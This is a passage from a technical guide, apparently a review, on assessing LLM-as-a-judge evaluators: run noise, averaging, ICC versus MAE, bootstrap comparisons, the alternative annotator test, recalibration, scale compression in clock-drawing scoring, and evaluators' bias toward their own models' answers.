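Averaging *K* independent runs cuts the run variance to 1/*K* of its original size but leaves the rest of the error unchanged. Averaging therefore helps less when run variance is a smaller share of the total error.

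The public health study reports the mean SD, but the formula uses the mean variance. Squaring the mean SD gives 0.077 for Public-Evaluator and 0.589 for DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 2% and 12% of their MSEs. These estimates assume that the published MSEs come from single runs and that every score has the same SD.

The second assumption is wrong, since 55% of Public-Evaluator's scores didn't vary at all. If the other 45% all had an SD of 0.62, the run variance would be 0.17, or 4% of the MSE. The same adjustment gives 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These are minimum estimates, because unequal SDs raise the average variance. If all 22 of Public-Evaluator's large swings were scores that flipped between 0 and 10 in one run out of ten, run noise would be about 10% of its MSE. Reporting the mean within-item variance would make these assumptions unnecessary.

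Even if run noise makes up 10% of Public-Evaluator's squared error, removing all of it would lower the RMSE only from 2.03 to 1.93. If it makes up 14% of DeepSeek's, removing it would lower the RMSE from 2.20 to 2.04. Most of the remaining error is disagreement with the experts that persists from run to run, and part of it is noise in the experts' own scores.

### Averaging runs and turning sampling off

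Experiments with repeated scoring also show small gains. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. The table gives each model's agreement with itself over three runs (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement) and its accuracy against human labels. Accuracy gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

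| Judge | Self-agreement | Single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same model.

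Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide better evidence that sampling and averaging can help. On a benchmark of varied open-ended tasks, they compared a single score generated without sampling to the average of five sampled scores. Averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666 for GPT-4o and from 0.593 to 0.641 for Llama 3.1 70B. Based on the squared correlations, the unexplained variation fell by 7% and 9%, respectively.

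The median and the majority vote helped less than the average in both cases. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that when the evaluator splits its scores between 4 and 5, the average can be 4.5, while the other two methods usually give one or the other. The average of many sampled scores approximates the expected score described in the section on fine-tuning. With sampling turned off, the evaluator returns its most likely score every time, which hides its uncertainty.

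Sunkavalli's essay judges reached a run-to-run reliability of 0.80 with at most two runs. Even when their scores were averaged over three runs, they were less accurate than a second trained human rater on three of the four sets of English essays.

Random variation between runs mostly cancels out in averages over many answers, but it can still matter when two systems have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range of scores across systems, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

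### Decisions about single answers

Suppose an answer must score at least 7 before patients see it, and an evaluator gives one answer a 7 in 60% of runs and a 6 in the rest. Two runs would lead to different decisions 48% of the time, even though the scores never differ by more than one point and their SD is only 0.49.

If the team repeats the call five times, the result still depends on how it combines the scores. A majority vote would pass the answer 68% of the time. The average would reach 7 only if all five scores were 7, which happens 8% of the time. With many more runs, the two rules would almost always disagree, with the vote passing the answer and the average failing it. The team therefore has to choose its rule in advance. It could also send an answer to a human whenever the runs fall on both sides of the pass mark, which would flag this answer 91% of the time with five runs.

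Choosing the best of several outputs is also sensitive to small changes in score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) re-scored eight attempts at each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the attempts, but the set of top-scoring attempts was the same in all three scorings for only 41% of the tables. When ties went to the earliest attempt, the same attempt won every time for 64% of the tables, so some of the instability came from ties. The remaining instability is unsurprising, because a change in any of the eight scores can produce a new winner.

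### Repeatable scores that differ from the experts'

Kiuchi and colleagues had four LLM evaluators from 2026 score each of their 18 counselling sessions three times on five dimensions. The ICCs in the table measure agreement between repeated runs. The last column gives the mean absolute difference from the expert panel's scores on the 1–5 scale, averaged over the dimensions.

| Evaluator | Average ICC | Lowest and highest ICC | Difference from experts |
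|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 | 0.33, 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Fable 5 | 0.82 | 0.46, 0.96 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 0.66, 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.38, 0.95 | 1.21 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was closest to the experts but only third in repeatability. GPT-5.5 was almost as repeatable as Fable 5 but much further from the experts. With four evaluators and 18 sessions, these results can't rule out a weak relationship between repeatability and agreement, but they show that neither predicts the other well. The differences from the experts were calculated after averaging three runs, which removed much of the run noise. Even so, GPT-5.5's average score for overall quality, for example, was 1.53 points too high.

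All four evaluators had their lowest run-to-run ICC on softening sustain talk, the counsellor's handling of a client's reasons not to change, but their scores for it weren't necessarily noisier. Claude Opus 4.8 had an ICC of 0.33 on this dimension and 0.86 on cultivating change talk. Combining these ICCs with the published means and standard deviations gives a run-to-run SD of about 0.24 points for both. The ICCs differ because Claude gave nearly every session about a 4 for softening sustain talk, while its scores for change talk varied much more. A team that saw only the ICCs might try to reduce the randomness, when the problem is that the scores hardly distinguish the sessions.

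GPT-5.5's empathy scores partly resemble those of Evaluator F. It gave a 4 in all 36 of its ratings of the twelve sessions in which the counsellor followed a structured prompt, while the experts' ratings of those sessions averaged about 3.2. Its run-to-run ICC for empathy was still 0.92 because it scored the other six sessions lower, so the high ICC mostly reflects the difference between these two groups of sessions.

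These run-to-run ICCs are much higher than the 0.03 to 0.26 for single experts, but that doesn't make the models better raters. The experts' ICCs reflect disagreement between people, while three runs of one model share the same biases. It would be fairer to compare the models with experts who each scored the same sessions again after a few weeks. Haldar and Hockenmaier likewise recommend measuring how consistently human raters repeat their own scores, which existing benchmarks rarely do.

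The two small judges in Tiwari's study are a more extreme case. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score in all three runs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet both judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, and Llama, the more repeatable of the two, had the larger average error. Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

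Yamauchi and colleagues also show, within a single model, that measuring only stability can miss a large drop in correlation with human scores. When they removed the scoring criteria and the reference answer from GPT-4o's prompt, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.487, while its self-agreement over five runs fell only from 0.908 to 0.896.

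## Comparing evaluator models fairly

Yan and colleagues had experts score 100 answers. Against those scores, the fine-tuned Public-Evaluator had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.426, and GPT-5 mini had an MAE of 1.438. Whether this 0.012-point difference is meaningful depends on how the researchers set up the comparison and how precisely they could measure it with 100 answers.

### Setting up the comparison

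All the evaluators should score the same items, including those on which some fail. If one model returns no usable score for the four longest answers and the team drops those answers for that model alone, that model is tested on an easier set than the others. It is fairer to drop them for every model and report the number of failures.

The evaluators should also get the same question, reference answer, rubric and temperature. An identical prompt still favors a fine-tuned evaluator, which has seen thousands of examples in exactly that format, while a general model may have seen none. A few examples can make a large difference. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), adding four scored examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt raised its correlation with expert ratings of summaries from 0.49 to 0.60. A team can report two comparisons, one with an identical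 prompt and one with the best prompt it could find for each model with similar effort.

The most important baseline is the base model before fine-tuning, because only that comparison shows what fine-tuning added. The model that supplied the labels is also worth testing. Public-Evaluator's MAE is already about the same as that of Qwen3-Max, its main source of labels, so more labels from Qwen3-Max would probably not help much.

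Comparing a fine-tuned evaluator with a current general model shows whether fine-tuning was worthwhile, but this baseline goes out of date quickly. Yan and colleagues included an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as raters. A team that relies on its evaluator outperforming general models should repeat the comparison when new models come out.

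The human baseline is how closely one expert's scores match the others'. Yan and colleagues describe their experts' agreement as high but give no figure for it, so it is hard to tell how much room an MAE of 1.43 leaves for improvement.

It helps if the experts who score the test items did not write the rubric, since an evaluator built on the rubric may miss whatever its writers missed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested RubricsTree, a Google system that scores health advice with more than 100 yes-or-no checks, against six experts who had not helped write the checks. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) with these experts was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an earlier evaluator that gave broader ratings. Some of that gain may come from yes-or-no checks being easier to agree on.

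Finally, researchers should not use the test items to choose a prompt or a checkpoint (a saved stage of training). Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each one's MAE has a standard error of 0.145, and their errors correlate at 0.9. The best of the ten will look about 0.07 points better than average by chance, which is more than Public-Evaluator's lead over Qwen3-Max.

Omar and colleagues' results probably contain some of this luck. With one standard prompting technique, their models qualified to replace a human rater in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model could use whichever technique did best on the same items. A team can avoid this problem by making such choices on a separate development set and scoring the test set only after everything else is settled.

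### Paired bootstrap intervals

Some answers are hard for every evaluator to score, often because the expert's own score is unusual. Comparing evaluators answer by answer removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty. The table shows invented absolute errors for two evaluators on eight answers.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
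| Evaluator H | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.125 |
| H minus G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |

G and H scored the same eight answers, and H was never better than G on any of them. The standard error of the 0.625 difference, calculated from the eight differences, is 0.18. If G and H had scored different answers, the standard error would be 0.67, and the difference could easily be chance.

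A paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the average difference. It draws eight answers at random from the eight, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their differences, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages. Here the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.88. Eight answers are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the procedure is the same with 500.

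The method also works for the ICC. Each draw recalculates both evaluators' ICCs on the same resampled answers and records the difference. Related scores have to stay together, so a draw that includes an answer should include its scores on all the dimensions. If several answers come from one dialogue, the draw should select whole dialogues.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Training the same model again with a different random seed could produce a somewhat better or worse evaluator, so a claim that a training method works needs several training runs. Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. With fourteen independent comparisons between equally good evaluators, there is about an even chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero.

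### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to check whether an evaluator can replace a human rater. Having a lower error than another model doesn't show that it can. The test omits one expert at a time and checks, for each answer, whether the evaluator or the omitted expert is closer to the remaining experts. It measures closeness as the root mean squared distance from their scores, and counts a tie in favour of both.

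The table applies this to the five answers in the first section's rater table. The MAE columns use the average of the two remaining experts' scores as the reference.

| Expert left out | Expert's MAE | Evaluator's MAE | Expert at least as close | Evaluator at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60% | 60% |

Because the evaluator is cheaper than an expert, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the expert's percentage and checks whether the evaluator's percentage is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points when the human raters are experts, 15 for trained non-experts and 10 for crowdworkers. The evaluator passes if, after a correction for multiple comparisons, it meets this standard against at least half of the experts.

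The evaluator in the table fails because five answers are too few to establish anything. If the same pattern continued, it would beat B and C after about 90 answers and pass with two wins out of three. It would not beat A, because it trails A by 20 points, the full allowance. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 answers are usually enough with an allowance of that size.

The choice of ε strongly affects whether a model passes. Across the ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 30 points, and nearly every one failed when it was below 5. The suggested values also make experts easier to replace than crowdworkers, which makes sense given what experts cost but is worrying where mistakes are dangerous. A team could report results for several values of ε instead of defending one.

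Each dimension needs its own test. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and borders. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, every model did well on sensitivity, but on four of the ten questions none passed.

An evaluator can also pass without telling good answers from bad. In one set of summaries, 89% of the expert scores for consistency were 5, so an evaluator that always gave a 5 would tie or win at least 89% of the time. Mistral-7B passed on consistency mainly because it also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to answers with rare scores, which reduces the problem.

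Unreliable experts cause a similar problem. Suppose the true scores have variance *s*² and each expert's errors have variance *v*. The expected squared difference between two experts' scores is 2*v*, while for an expert and an evaluator that gives every answer the average score it is *s*² + *v*. The constant evaluator therefore matches an expert better than another expert does whenever *v* is larger than *s*², which is when the ICC of a single expert is below 0.5. That ICC was between 0.03 and 0.26 on Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling panel, so an evaluator that gave every session the same score could look better than most of the experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the experts agree and using a smaller allowance when they agree poorly.

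Omar and colleagues' newer test, AltRA-Test, partly deals with this by using a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The test also works when different people rated different items, as on the counselling panel. Each round of its paired bootstrap resamples the items, draws three human scores for each, and replaces one with the model's score to form a mixed panel. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is no more than a small margin below the human panel's in at least 95% of rounds. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if the humans' agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's must be at least 0.56.

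In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models that were less noisy than the human raters passed the test, compared with fewer than 5% of noisier ones. On a set of images with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. A model that answered at random could still pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

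Yan and colleagues needed separate scores from at least three experts for each answer, rather than a single reference score, to run either test.

### Fifteen evaluators on 100 answers

The table lists the evaluators that Yan and colleagues compared, in order of MAE.

| Evaluator | MAE | Gap from Public-Evaluator | ICC | Rank by ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 1.422 | −0.004 | 0.9586 | 5 |
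| Public-Evaluator | 1.426 | – | 0.9735 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.438 | 0.012 | 0.9733 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.462 | 0.036 | 0.9642 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.481 | 0.055 | 0.9519 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.483 | 0.057 | 0.9593 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.503 | 0.078 | 0.9578 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.523 | 0.097 | 0.9186 | 10 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.575 | 0.149 | 0.9512 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.588 | 0.162 | 0.9515 | 8 |
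| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 1.734 | 0.308 | 0.9133 | 11 |
| Clinical-Judge | 2.012 | 0.586 | 0.3591 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.038 | 0.612 | 0.8970 | 12 |
| Expert-Guided Evaluator | 2.163 | 0.737 | 0.8541 | 14 |
| Qwen-Flash | 2.403 | 0.977 | 0.8744 | 13 |

We can estimate the precision of these MAEs from the published errors. For Public-Evaluator, the mean squared error (MSE) minus the squared MAE is 4.13 − 2.03 = 2.10, so the absolute errors have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.45. If each of the 100 answers counts as one data point, the standard error of the MAE is 1.45 / √100 = 0.145, and the 95% interval is about 1.14 to 1.71. Each answer has six scores, one per dimension, so the true standard error is probably smaller. It would be 0.06 if all 600 errors were independent, but errors in scores of the same answer are unlikely to be.

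With 100 data points and no pairing, the gap between Public-Evaluator and another leading evaluator has a standard error of about 0.21. Only the gaps to the last four evaluators in the table are clearly larger than chance would produce. The 0.31-point gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B has a standard error of 0.22, so it could be due to chance.

Pairing the errors by answer would probably change that conclusion. If the absolute errors of the trained and untrained models correlate at 0.7 across answers, the standard error of their difference falls to 0.12, and the gain is about two and a half times that standard error. Any correlation above roughly 0.5 would be enough to change the conclusion. Correlations that high are plausible because both models started from the same weights and are compared with the same expert scores, including any oddities in them. The improvement is therefore probably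 real, but Yan and colleagues would need the individual scores to show it.

Public-Evaluator would not be distinguishable from Qwen-Plus or GPT-5 mini at any plausible correlation. One wrong verdict on a multiple-choice answer shifts that answer's accuracy score by ten points and adds 10 / 600 = 0.017 to the evaluator's MAE, which is more than the MAE gap between Public-Evaluator and GPT-5 mini.

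The 0.0002 lead in ICC is just as uninformative, because with 100 data points the 95% interval around 0.9735 runs from about 0.96 to 0.98. The untrained model's interval, 0.87 to 0.94, lies entirely below that range, so the ICC is better evidence than the MAE that training helped.

The rankings by MAE and ICC differ. Qwen-Plus has the lowest MAE but only the fifth-highest ICC. Clinical-Judge and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same MAE, but their ICCs are 0.36 and 0.90, respectively. Gemini's scores may be higher or lower than the experts' by a fairly constant amount, since a constant offset doesn't affect the consistency ICC. The published table omits the bias and spread of the scores, so this is a guess.

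### Checking the figures against each other

The evaluators give whole-number scores. If the experts did too, the absolute errors over 600 scores must add up to a whole number, and so must the squared errors. GPT-5 mini's MAE of 1.4383 corresponds to a total of 863, and its MSE of 4.1617 to a total of 2,497. Six other evaluators also have whole-number totals for both measures. For all seven, the two totals are either both odd or both even, as they must be if the errors are whole numbers, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The MAE and MSE therefore almost certainly describe single scores on single dimensions.

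Public-Evaluator's MAE and RMSE fit 594 scores, not 600, with absolute errors totaling 847 and squared errors totaling 2,453. This suggests that one of the 100 answers is missing from its row, although the figures would also fit 540 scores, or 90 answers. If one answer is missing and Public-Evaluator's errors on it added up to more than 16 points, GPT-5 mini would have the lower MAE on the full set. A wrong verdict on one multiple-choice answer would account for ten of those points.

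The ICC can't describe the same single scores. For two sets of scores,

ICC(C,1) = 1 − (MSE − bias²) / (sum of the two variances)

The bias can't be larger than the MAE, so bias² is at most 2.03, and the numerator is at least 2.10. On a scale from 0 to 10, the largest possible SD is 5, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 10. The table shows the highest ICC possible given Public-Evaluator's errors.

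| SD of both sets of scores | Highest ICC, largest possible bias | ICC with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.884 | 0.771 |
| 2.5 | 0.832 | 0.670 |

Even the most extreme case is below the reported 0.9735. An SD of 2.5 is more realistic and would put the ICC for single scores between 0.67 and 0.83.

Clinical-Judge's results lower the limit further, without guessing the SD. If its ICC of 0.359 is for single scores, the variance of its scores plus the variance of the experts' scores is at most 7.11 / 0.641 = 11.1. The experts' variance alone is then also at most 11.1, so Public-Evaluator's ICC is at most 1 − 2.10 / (11.1 + 25) = 0.942.

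Averaging six separate ICCs, one for each dimension, would loosen these limits, because the bias could then be concentrated in one or two dimensions. But with SDs near 2.5, an average of 0.9735 would require almost all of the evaluator's error to be a steady offset in those dimensions.

A more likely explanation is that Yan and colleagues averaged each answer's six scores before calculating the ICC. They define their measures for individual dimensions and for the overall average, but don't state which the published ICC uses. If the errors on the six dimensions were independent and unbiased, averaging would cut their variance to 4.13 / 6 = 0.69. With an SD of 3 for both sets of averages, the ICC would then be 1 − 0.69 / 18 = 0.96. If the errors correlated at 0.3, it would be only 0.90. Averaging could produce a value near 0.97, but only under fairly favourable conditions.

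The paper's appendix also defines a multivariate ICC:

ICC_mv = 1 − |SS_W| / |SS_T|

SS_W is a matrix that measures how far the expert's and evaluator's scores for the same answer differ, SS_T measures the total variation, and the bars stand for determinants, which reduce each matrix to a single number. If the evaluator's scores are unrelated to the experts' but have the same averages, the ratio is 1/2 for one dimension and (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 for six. The coefficient is then 0.984, which looks like excellent agreement. A difference in averages can lower it only to 0.969. The published ICCs can't come from this formula, because thirteen of the fifteen are below 0.969 and would imply evaluators worse than one that ignored the answers. If such a coefficient appears elsewhere, a value of 0.98 is not evidence of good agreement.

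Multiple-choice questions can also raise the ordinary ICC, much as adding a blank answer and a perfect one did for Evaluator C. Suppose half of 100 answers are multiple-choice, with 35 right and 15 wrong, and the evaluator gives all of them the correct accuracy score. On the 50 open answers, the experts' and the evaluator's scores each have a mean of 7 and a variance of 4, and their differences also have a variance of 4. The ICC for the open answers is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. For all 100 answers, each set of scores has a variance of 12.5 and the differences have a variance of 2, so the ICC is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. Slightly more than half of the questions in the full benchmark are multiple-choice, so agreement on accuracy should be reported separately for open answers.

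### What to report

The table gives invented entries for an evaluator that scores completeness. For each kind of entry, it also gives the doubt about the public health results that such an entry would have settled.

| What to report | Example | Doubt it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and number of scores | 300 answers with one score each, none missing | Whether the errors and the ICC describe the same data |
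| Reference score and its SD | Mean of three experts, SD 2.2 | How high the ICC could be |
| Evaluator's SD and bias | SD 2.0, bias +0.2 | Whether the evaluator is lenient or compresses its scores |
| MAE and RMSE over all scores | 1.08 and 1.36 | Why most RMSEs are below the root of the MSE but two match it |
| ICC with its form and interval | ICC(C,1) 0.80, from 0.75 to 0.83 | Whether an offset counts as disagreement |
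| Paired difference from each baseline | 0.41 lower MAE than the untrained model, from 0.28 to 0.54 | Which gaps are larger than chance |
| One expert against the others | MAE 1.2, evaluator 1.1 against the same experts | Whether the error is large by human standards |
| Results by question type | Open and multiple-choice answers listed separately | How much easy items raise the ICC |
| Choice of prompt and checkpoint | Made on 150 other answers | Whether selection flattered the evaluator |

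A reader can recalculate the ICC from the other figures in these entries. In the example, 1 − (1.36² − 0.2²) / (2.2² + 2.0²) = 0.80, which matches the reported ICC.

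## Testing the evaluator where it will be used

An MAE or ICC measures how closely an evaluator's scores matched expert scores on a set of test answers. In use, the evaluator may be given more very bad answers, answers from a new chatbot, answers to a different kind of question, or answers that a developer has already selected for their high scores. It can fail on any of these while its overall agreement looks good, and each kind of failure needs a different check.

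### Very low and very high scores

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested language models as raters of a screening test for cognitive impairment. The person being screened draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and human raters score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers took 100 drawings at each score from a large survey of older Americans, except at 0, where only 97 were available.

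GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, and its MAE was 0.67. But it scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as a 1, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as a 4. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made its scores less accurate overall.

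Zhang and colleagues call this a central tendency effect, in which a rater avoids the ends of the scale. They point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so it could give top scores. The table shows how it scored the best 200 drawings. The last two numbers in the second row follow from the share of these drawings that GPT-5 scored above 3.

| Human score | GPT-5 gave 5 | GPT-5 gave 4 | GPT-5 gave 3 or less |
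|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 60 | 18 |
| 4 | 26 | 54 | 20 |

The rows for 4 and 5 are almost the same, so a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 barely distinguished between the two scores. At the low end, a tendency to avoid 0s is a better explanation. GPT-5 gave too few 0s, but the ones it gave were usually right, with 34 going to drawings that deserved a 0 and only 2 to drawings that deserved a 1.

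Not all of these errors affect screening. The study treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so giving a 1 instead of a 0, or a 4 instead of a 5, doesn't change the screening result. The harmful errors are those that give good drawings a score of 3 or below. The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 people, of whom 200 made drawings that a human would score 3 or below.

| Rater | MAE | Within one point | Correctly flagged (of 200) | Wrongly flagged (of 800) |
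|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned image model | 0.52 | 91% | 182 | 120 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 176 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 194 | 440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 198 | 576 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 192 | 552 |

GPT-5.4's MAE is only 0.08 points higher than GPT-5's, but it would wrongly flag almost three times as many people. The actual numbers would depend on how many of the 800 people scored a 4 and how many scored a 5.

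A team can look for such problems by grouping its test answers by expert score and plotting the evaluator's average signed error for each group. A line that starts above zero and ends below it indicates compression. Some slope is normal, because the evaluator can only err upwards on an answer that experts scored 0, and noise in the expert scores adds to the slope. Even the fine-tuned image model made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Plotting one expert's scores against the other experts' on the same chart shows how much slope to expect from a competent human. If there is a pass mark, the team should also count how many answers in each group the evaluator puts on the wrong side of it.

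A test set with equal numbers of items at each score makes the ends of the scale easy to examine, but its overall MAE won't match the MAE in use. The team can estimate the MAE in use by weighting each score's error by how common that score is in practice.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration leaves the evaluator unchanged and corrects its scores, using a sample of answers that experts have also scored. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of doing this on five datasets with five-point scales. The best-ranked method was quantile matching, which replaces each evaluator score with the expert score at the same percentile.

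Suppose an evaluator scores 100 answers, giving 10 a 2, 50 a 3 and 40 a 4. Experts give 10 of the same answers a 1, 20 a 2, 30 a 3, 25 a 4 and 15 a 5. The evaluator's 2s cover the lowest 10% of its scores, as the experts' 1s do, so they become 1s. Its 3s reach the 60th percentile, as the experts' 3s do, so they stay the same. Its 4s reach the 100th percentile, as the experts' 5s do, so they become 5s. The corrected scores range from 1 to 5, but 40 answers now have a 5 when experts gave only 15, because a correction based on the score alone can't separate answers that the evaluator scored the same.

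Quantile matching lowered the median MAE by 31%, to 0.53 points. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after recalibration. Most of the methods never reverse the order of two scores, so they can't move a good answer above a bad one that the evaluator ranked higher.

Recalibration needs little data. Stopping after 200 labelled examples typically left the error 5–6% above its lowest level, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. But no method did well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each rubric or dimension.

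Restoring the spread of the scores can conflict with reducing the error. Suppose the evaluator's scores have a correlation of *r* with the experts', whose standard deviation is *s*. If a correction gives the evaluator's scores the same mean and spread as the experts', then

MSE = 2(1 − *r*)*s*²

The straight-line correction with the smallest squared error gives

MSE = (1 − *r*²)*s*²

At a correlation of 0.5, the first is *s*², which is no better than giving every answer the experts' average score, and the second is 0.75*s*². At 0.9, they are nearly equal (0.20*s*² and 0.19*s*²). Matching the spread therefore makes sense for an evaluator that already ranks answers well, but it makes a weak evaluator's scores more extreme without making them much more trustworthy.

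Methods that minimise squared error usually narrow the range of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression on 300 expert-panel scores of diagnoses made by language models. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting correction that never reverses the order of two scores. The correction removed the judges' excessive strictness but narrowed the range of their scores. The paper attributes the narrowing to the maximum score of 5, though an imperfect correlation between the judges' and experts' scores would have the same effect.

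The slope of a straight-line correction equals *r* times the experts' standard deviation divided by the evaluator's. If *r* stays the same, compressing the evaluator's scores therefore raises the slope, and evaluator B's compressed scores needed a slope of 2. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts human scores from a judge's scores and interprets a slope far below 1 as a sign that the judge compresses its scores, but a slope that low is more likely to mean the opposite. A slope of 1 can also mislead, because an evaluator with half the experts' spread and a correlation of 0.5 has a slope of exactly 1, although it is both compressed and inaccurate.

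A correction can change the order of answers if it uses more than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also uses the length of each answer, because LLM judges often prefer long answers regardless of quality. It reports that this improved the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test recalibration on the clock drawings. A lower cut-off might remove many of Gemini's false alarms, at the risk of missing some impaired people. No correction based on GPT-5's scores could separate the 4s from the 5s.

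### Answers from particular systems

An evaluator can agree well with experts overall and still favour one system. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Five language models answered each question, and physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten physicians rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Nine language models, including the five that wrote the answers, then marked all the answers.

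On the core set, the best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well as a single physician did. Its chance-corrected agreement with the majority was 0.694, and a single physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709.

The researchers also compared each evaluator's marks with those that evaluators from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five answer-writing models marked their own answers correct more often than evaluators from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Qwen3-4B marked its own answers correct less often, by 4 points. In five of six comparisons, evaluators also favoured answers from another model in their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

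These gaps between evaluators don't prove that the more generous one was wrong. A model might correctly give credit for unusual wording in its own answers when other evaluators don't. Physicians had marked almost all of the same answers, so a more direct test would compare each evaluator's marks with theirs, separately for each source of answers.

A bias of this size can change a ranking with little effect on overall agreement. According to the physicians, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 56.6%. If an evaluator is accurate on average for the other four models but marks an extra 10% of GPT-5 Nano's answers correct, GPT-5 Nano scores 66.6% and takes first place. Its answers are a fifth of the total, so the bias changes 2% of all marks and lowers overall agreement by at most 2 percentage points.

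A team can check for bias for or against particular systems by calculating the evaluator's average signed error separately for each one. With 200 answers per system and an evaluator that disagrees with experts on 12% of them, the standard error of that average is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a bias of 10 points but not one of 3. Philipp and colleagues also recommend choosing evaluators from different model families than the systems under test where possible.

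The study also compared how often physicians and evaluators abstained, which the agreement figures leave out. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 answers, and five other evaluators abstained on at most 0.5%. The two evaluators that abstained most often were the two least accurate, and neither abstained much more on hard questions than on easy ones. The agreement figures therefore don't cover the cases that a physician would have passed to a colleague.

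A team therefore can't rely on an evaluator to flag the answers that need expert review. The team could instead send an answer to an expert when repeated runs give different scores or when the evaluator gives its chosen score a low probability. To test this, the team should check whether the evaluator makes more errors on those answers than on the rest.

### Unfamiliar questions and answers

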